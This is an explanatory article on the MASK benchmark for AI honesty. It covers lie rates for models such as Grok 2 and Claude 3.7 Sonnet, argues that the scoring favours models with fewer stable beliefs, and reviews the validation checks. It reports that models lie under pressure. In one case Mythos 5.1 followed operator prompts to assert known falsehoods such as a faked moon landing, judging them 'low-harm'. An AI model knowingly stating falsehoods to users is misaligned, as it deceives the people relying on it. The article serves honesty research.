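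The researchers don't elicit a belief for one of the six kinds of example. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that these examples state the relevant facts in the prompt and then encourage the model to tell the user something else.

### MASK results and how to read them

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. The table gives the share of examples on which five of them lied.

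| Model | Lies |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

The honesty score is 100% minus this figure, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4%. But none of the leading models in the comparison was explicitly honest on more than 46% of examples. Claude must therefore have been evasive or had no stable belief on at least 27% of examples, and these outcomes raise the score as much as honest answers do.

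This scoring can favour models that know less. Suppose two models each lie on 40% of the examples where they have a stable belief. If one has such a belief on 90 of 100 examples and the other on 50, the first lies 36 times and the second 20 times. Their honesty scores are 64% and 80%, although they lie at the same rate when they have a stable belief. A tester should also report the number of lies divided by the number of stable beliefs.

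The problem affects one of the paper's main findings. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Larger models also passed the belief checks more often, which gave them more chances to lie. Larger models weren't more honest on this test, but part of the decline in honesty scores may come from their more stable beliefs.

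Ren and colleagues checked the method in two ways. People labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, after removing the pressure, whether its earlier answer had been truthful. Its non-evasive replies agreed with the automated verdict in 83.6% of cases. GPT-4o lied in roughly half of these cases or more, so a model that always said it had lied would also have agreed fairly often.

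Later scores should be compared with care because testers report results differently. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that 53.6% of Llama-3.3-70B's answers were honest, rising to 81.2% when the researchers adjusted the model's internal states as it wrote. Anthropic instead reports how often a model did *not* contradict its belief. These figures are comparable only if both testers count evasions the same way.

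On Anthropic's 904-prompt version of the test, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the company's other models since Mythos Preview. The drop came from cases where the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) steered it towards false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, the model identified the claims as false but went along with them, partly because it rated them "low-harm".

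The belief check worked in these cases, since the model knew it was writing something untrue. It is less clear whether the model meant to deceive anyone. Ren and colleagues tried to build that intent into their examples by avoiding silly or obviously fictional requests, but they didn't check for it separately. A tester could also ask the model whether the reader would take the text as a sincere claim, and count a contradiction as a lie only if the model answers yes.
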